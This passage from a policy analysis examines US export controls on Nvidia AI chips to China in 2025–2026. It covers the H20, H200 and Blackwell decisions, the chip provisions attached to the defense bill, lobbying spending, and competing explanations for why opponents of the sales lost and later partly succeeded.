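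*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that corporate profits could override national security. By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to negotiate a final text, the stage at which Nvidia and the White House had defeated the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

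The scandal broke during those negotiations. On November 12, the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting China's access to the chips. By July, the bills' supporters already had a plan for passing them, so the scandal can't explain why the bills were written or added to the defense bill, but it made removing them much harder for Republican leaders.

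Nvidia also changed its approach on November 30, when it announced stronger export control and national security programs (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). It would require foreign "neoclouds," companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use software that can track Nvidia's processors for US government audits.

### What the defense bill would do

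On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three bills to the NDAA. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and cites a Bloomberg report that leaders expected to release the full NDAA within days. Congress had not yet voted on it.

| Measure | What it would do | Policy in early December 2026 |
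|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | The president withheld Blackwell by choice, and BIS licensed the H200 case by case |
| Remote-access language | Restrict Chinese AI companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers | The BIS rule of November 19 |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Nvidia's own tracking program for foreign neoclouds |
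| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools, with 150 days for allies to align their rules | Looser controls in the Netherlands and Japan than in the US |

The package would still allow H200 licenses, so on that point it is weaker than the SAFE Chips Act of December 2025, which would have required the Commerce Department to deny them all. The new 30-day review might stop some sales, but probably not many. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn an executive decision without passing a measure that the president can veto. Congress has a similar review of large arms sales, and in 2019 Trump vetoed all three resolutions it passed against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The new review would still matter if it forced officials to tell Congress about licenses beforehand. The public didn't learn who had received H200 licenses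 in 2026 until a House committee published the records that November.

The 18-month Blackwell ban would turn Trump's policy into law. If Congress passed it in December 2026, it would expire in June 2028, while Trump was still in office. Nvidia had already shipped its next generation, Vera Rubin, by November 2026, so Blackwell could be at least a generation behind Nvidia's best chips when the ban expired, as the H200 was when Trump approved its sale to China.

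The other measures could change more in practice. Epoch AI estimated that about half of the chips smuggled into China in 2025 were Blackwells. The US already barred their sale to China, so a second ban would not affect that trade, but tracking might. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. However, Beijing cited similar tracking proposals in 2025 when it questioned the security of the H20, and a legal requirement could give it a stronger reason to refuse the H200.

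Putting the remote-access restrictions into law would also make them last longer. BIS created them by rule, without a vote in Congress, and could withdraw them the same way, as the administration did with the Diffusion Rule.

The MATCH Act addresses the argument that Huawei will supply any chips Nvidia doesn't. Huawei's manufacturers depend on foreign tools that need regular maintenance, so restricting both the tools and their maintenance would limit how fast Huawei can fill the gap. Negotiators softened the maintenance restrictions to let companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML service restricted tools in China with US permission. ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

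### Where Trump and Nvidia stood

At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks, who championed the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate, reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. If Nvidia had come to support the legislation, it did so about two months after lobbying to weaken it, and by then it had little chance of stopping it.

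Trump's position on the bills was less clear. In 2025 the White House had worked openly against the GAIN AI Act. In November 2026 Trump said the US had "a very good relationship with China right now," and he helped Huang get his job back, but his administration also issued the remote-access rule. He had already refused to allow Blackwell sales, so he had little reason to oppose a ban on them. He had more reason to oppose the congressional review and the restrictions on chipmaking tools, because they would limit what he could offer Xi.

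Trump would have to veto the entire defense bill to stop the chip provisions after a final vote. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Trump vetoed the annual bill once, in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

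## Why the opposition failed in 2025

Opponents of chip sales to China lost on the H20 in July 2025 and on the H200 in December. Between those defeats, they got the outcome they wanted on Blackwell chips, which Trump refused to sell to China. Lawmakers, reporters and participants have blamed the defeats on the president's legal powers, Nvidia's influence, the trade talks, the threat from Huawei, Republican deference to Trump, and the opponents' own weaknesses. A good explanation must also account for the Blackwell refusal and the tightening of late 2026.

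### The president's discretion and the courts

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) leaves export decisions almost entirely to the executive branch, so opponents had to persuade Trump or get Congress to pass a law that he could veto. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in November 2025 that Trump would decide personally and that he understood Xi Jinping "the best," Bloomberg reported. In September 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Congress should set AI export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks with China that include technology executives, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

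People who lose a fight over regulation can usually go to court. When a federal agency reverses itself, they can argue that the reversal was "arbitrary and capricious," which roughly means that the agency didn't give good reasons for it. The Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration on this ground in 1983, because officials hadn't adequately explained why they scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts.

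The H20 decision was hard to challenge in court with the same argument, because ECRA exempts export controls from this kind of lawsuit and the sales probably didn't break any specific prohibition that a court could still enforce. The argument otherwise seemed to fit. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the chip might end up in Chinese supercomputers, and in July it promised licenses without publishing any new finding about that risk.

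The same discretion over chip exports let the government block the H20 in April without a public hearing, and later let Trump withhold Blackwell. It left opponents with no other recourse once Trump had decided, but it doesn't explain why he decided against them.

### Huang's access and the lobbying money

Many accounts credit Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with defeating the opposition in 2025. He first met Trump on January 31, 2025, while the industry was reeling from DeepSeek's new models, according to *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* (Spiering, 2026). People familiar with the meeting said Huang and David Sacks were among the first technology leaders to offer Trump a plan for competing with China by removing obstacles to faster development. *The Trump-Jensen speakerphone diplomacy* (Chen, 2026) describes Trump and Huang moving from friction over policy to alignment.

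The timing of Huang's meetings with Trump seems to support this explanation, but it is only suggestive. Huang met Trump four days before Nvidia announced the return of the H20, again two days before the Commerce Department began issuing licenses in August, and again five days before Trump approved the H200. The Sun, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia was already frustrated before the August meeting because it had waited three weeks for the promised licenses. That meeting probably sped up the paperwork rather than changing the policy.

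It's also easy to overlook the times when Huang's access to Trump didn't get him what he wanted. The government restricted the H20 less than ten weeks after Huang's first meeting with Trump and five days after the dinner at Mar-a-Lago. In October, Huang's request to sell Blackwell chips failed. If a president often meets an executive, many of the president's decisions will come soon after a meeting, whatever they discussed.

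Nvidia also spent far more on lobbying in 2025 than in 2024. The table combines annual totals from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* with quarterly figures from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and Quiver Quantitative, which tracks lobbying disclosures.

| Company | Interest in the dispute | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
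| Nvidia | Wanted to sell to China | 2024 | $640,000 |
| Nvidia | Wanted to sell to China | 2025 | $4.95 million |
| Nvidia | Wanted to sell to China | Fourth quarter of 2025 | $1.44 million |
| AMD | Wanted to sell to China | Third quarter of 2025 | $1.5 million |
| Anthropic | Wanted tighter controls | Third quarter of 2025 | About $1 million |
| Microsoft | Supported the GAIN AI Act | 2025 | $10.1 million |

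These amounts cover everything the companies lobbied on. Nvidia's filings also list quantum computing, energy and workforce development, so the company must have spent less on the GAIN AI Act than the $5 million that Senator Jim Banks cited at the December 2026 hearing.

Nvidia spent an average of about $1.2 million a quarter on lobbying in 2025, only slightly more than Anthropic spent in the third quarter, when its lobbying included export controls and the GAIN AI Act. Microsoft spent twice as much as Nvidia over the year. So the companies that wanted to sell the chips did not clearly outspend the companies on the other side, at least in their own names.

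Trade associations make the comparison less even. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million through the Semiconductor Industry Association to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Sources told CBS that Teter spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. Such contact probably matters more than a few million dollars of registered lobbying. Even so, Lutnick was one of the advisers who opposed Blackwell sales in October 2025.

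The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* reported in 2026 that the balance of lobbying spending had shifted. This was of limited help to the opponents because OpenAI belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, which urged Congress that September to keep a chip-tracking bill out of the defense bill. According to Roll Call, Anthropic was the notable exception among the major AI companies.

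Some critics point to Trump's financial interest in Nvidia. He bought Nvidia shares before his administration eased export restrictions, and Democrats were moving toward a formal inquiry, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump's Nvidia stock purchases face scrutiny as Democrats move towards formal inquiry* (2026). Tangermann's *Trump’s Deep Financial Ties to Nvidia Should Be a National Scandal* (2026) also cites the business interests of two of Trump's sons. The purchases are an obvious conflict of interest, but there is no public evidence that they influenced a licensing decision, and a shareholder would also have had reason to allow Blackwell sales. More evidence may come out, since American Oversight began its inquiry only on December 3 (*Watchdog Launches Investigation into Nvidia’s Influence Inside the Trump Administration*, 2026).

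### The trade talks and the argument about Huawei

"Export controls aren't in vogue," a former official under both Trump and Biden said in September 2025 (The Wire China, 2025). The official expected the administration to do little on controls until it had settled most of what Trump wanted on trade. This fits the H20 decision, which Lutnick tied to rare-earth magnets.

This explanation fits the H200 decision less well, because Trump announced no Chinese concession in return. However, Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* raised the question of how far he would go to steady ties with Xi, and noted that the two governments were preparing for meetings in 2026.

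But the talks did not stop every new restriction. On August 29, 2025, the administration issued a rule requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licenses to ship chipmaking equipment to their Chinese subsidiaries. Trump also withheld Blackwell chips at the Busan summit, although they might have been his most valuable concession.

The argument about Huawei has better direct evidence, but it comes only from an unnamed person who told Bloomberg Law that Huawei's systems had persuaded Trump to approve the H200. Tom's Hardware quoted a White House spokesman, Kush Desai, as saying the administration wanted American technology to dominate "without compromising on national security."

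The Huawei argument is, however, a weak reason for drawing the line between the H200 and Blackwell. On paper, Huawei's large system was faster than Nvidia's best Blackwell system. If that made it safe to sell the H200, it should have made it nearly as safe to sell a reduced Blackwell chip. Officials more likely decided to protect Blackwell first, and then saw Huawei's system as a good reason to sell the remaining chips.

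By December, Huang was also arguing that China wouldn't accept weakened chips. "We can't degrade the chips that we sell to China," he told reporters on December 3 (Fortune, 2025). This was hard to dispute, because Beijing had just spent months discouraging companies from buying the H20. But Huang said the same day that he was unsure whether China would accept the H200 (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips*, 2025).

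### Republicans and the recorded votes

In 2025, Congress came closest to a floor vote on the sales in October, when the Senate passed a defense bill containing the GAIN AI Act. The vote was 77 to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). When congressional leaders dropped the act in December, they also spared Republicans from choosing publicly between the act and the White House.

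Republicans were more willing to vote for controls that did not interfere with Trump's decisions. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0. Members could vote for its tracking requirements without opposing any licensed sale. Similarly, the defense package of December 2026 would ban Blackwell sales but still permit licenses for the H200.

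This suggests that Republicans avoided overruling Trump, but not necessarily that they privately disagreed with him. Some may have accepted his reasons for selling the H200, or considered smuggling the more urgent problem.

In The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), Chris MacKenzie, a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the hurdle for the 2026 bills was "getting the White House onboard" rather than Congress. He thought the Huang scandal would make it damaging for the White House to take Nvidia's side.

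### The opponents' own weaknesses

China hawks and AI safety advocates were hurt by not having a bill far along in Congress that would have stopped the H200. The GAIN AI Act did not forbid sales to China, and senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have blocked the H200, only four days before Trump approved the chip. The two groups wanted the controls for different reasons, but those differences don't seem to have caused them to lose any of the decisions in 2025.

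Few AI companies publicly supported the opponents. After the H200 decision, executives at leading American AI companies said they expected new competition from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, but they spoke only anonymously (Albergotti, 2025, *The biggest fear in the AI race is not sending chips*). Companies that rely on Nvidia for chips and want favorable treatment from the White House have good reasons not to criticize either.

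Public opinion gave opponents of the sales little leverage. Issue One says that roughly 80% of Americans support rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slow development, but that figure doesn't measure opinion on chip exports. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws despite that support. If he could ignore the public on AI rules, he had little to fear from voters over export licenses, which most people knew much less about.

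The "doomer" charge probably hurt the safety advocates' standing more than it hurt the case against selling the chips. Trump was still dismissing their warnings in September 2026. The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that he phoned Huang from the stage of a technology conference that month and said, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." But ARI's July 2025 letter had rested on national security, as did Secretary of State Marco Rubio's case against selling Blackwell.

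### Testing the explanations on four decisions

The table compares the two decisions that the opponents lost with the two that went their way.

| Possible cause | H20, July 2025: allowed | Blackwell, autumn 2025: refused | H200, December 2025: allowed | Late 2026: controls tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential discretion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though Congress was close to limiting it |
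| Huang's access to Trump | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, despite the scandal |
| Trade diplomacy with China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huawei and dependence arguments | Accepted | Made without success | Accepted | Made with less success |
| Republican leaders in Congress | Mostly left it to Trump | Senate included the GAIN AI Act | Dropped the GAIN AI Act | Backed three chip bills |
| Coalition's mixed aims and the "doomer" charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
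| Trump's senior advisers | Publicly supported the sale | Nearly all opposed it | Saw it as a compromise | Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule |

Discretion, access, trade diplomacy and the coalition's weaknesses were present every time, so none of them alone can explain the losses. They may still have been necessary. Without Huang's access, for example, Trump might never have considered selling the H200. The arguments about Huawei and dependence were also available each time, so they can't by themselves explain why Trump accepted them when he did.

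The behavior of Republican leaders helps explain what happened in late 2026, but not why Trump refused to allow Blackwell sales and then approved the H200 a month later. His senior advisers' positions fit all four decisions better. Rubio, Lutnick and others objected to selling Blackwell chips, and Trump dropped the idea. The advisers were not reported to have united in the same way against the H20 or the H200.

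This evidence has problems too. Officials publicly supported the H20 sales after the decision, when they had to defend it regardless of what they had said in private. The account of the Blackwell argument came from current and former officials, some of whom may have wanted credit for the result.

It is unclear why the advisers treated Blackwell and the H200 so differently. Blackwell's status as Nvidia's newest generation seems to have mattered more than its measured performance, because a reduced Blackwell chip might have been no better for training than the H200. Refusing Blackwell also affected the H200 decision by making that chip look like a compromise, so the opponents' success in the autumn may have contributed to their defeat in December.

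The timing suggests, but again does not prove, that the scandal caused the change in late 2026. White House officials had already given congressional staff feedback on the export control measures in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. They may have been asking for weaker bills, but they were negotiating before the scandal broke. The midterm elections also gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, which may have encouraged Republican leaders to settle the matter while they could still set the terms.

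Huang kept his influence with Trump after the scandal. A "war room" lobbied the president to bring him back, according to CNA's *Inside the ‘war room’ that lobbied Donald Trump* (2026). Trump did so while his administration was tightening the rules on Nvidia's chips, which is the clearest sign that his loyalty to Huang did not by itself determine chip policy.

### Did the opposition partly succeed?

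The opponents arguably did better in 2025 than their defeats suggest. Officials considered the views of Washington's security hawks when weighing their options for the H200, according to Bloomberg Law. Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* described the result as reserving Nvidia's newest designs for American buyers. Without any opposition, Trump might well have offered Xi a Blackwell chip in Busan.

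The outside campaign's share of the credit is harder to judge. Rubio had been a leading China hawk long before ARI organized its letter, and he could recognize without a think tank's help that Blackwell was sensitive.

Blocking sales of the reduced Blackwell chip was also a smaller victory than it looked. IFP estimated that unlimited H200 sales would reduce the American lead in computing power almost as much as selling that chip would. Some opponents had also lowered their demands by December, since the SAFE Chips Act would have let H20 sales continue.

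The bills are better evidence of partial success. Opponents kept working on them after losing in 2025, and by September 2026 the bills were included in legislation that Congress passes every year. Lawmakers therefore had something ready to pass when the scandal made Nvidia harder to defend.

### Beijing's refusal and Washington's delays

Beijing prevented far more sales than the American opponents did. It discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed sales, and in 2026 it let in only a small fraction of the H200s that the Commerce Department had licensed.

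In the first months of 2026, though, Washington was also holding up sales. Months after Trump's approval, Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, apparently because of delays at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Tom's Hardware reported. The bureau had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff. Soon after Trump took office, it had also told licensing officers to suspend all processing, a pause that lasted months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. A 43-day government shutdown slowed licensing further in late 2025.

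The opponents can't claim these delays as a success, because the delays also held up sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. By May, BIS had issued so many licenses that Beijing became the main limit on sales to China.

Nvidia said in 2026 that its H200 licenses had attracted little interest, which is hard to reconcile with the high prices in mainland China.

Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's chips hurt the opponents in 2025, because Huang could use the failure of the H20 as a reason to offer China a better chip. It helped them in 2026. H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call, so neither Nvidia nor the White House had much revenue to lose by the time Congress moved to restrict the trade.
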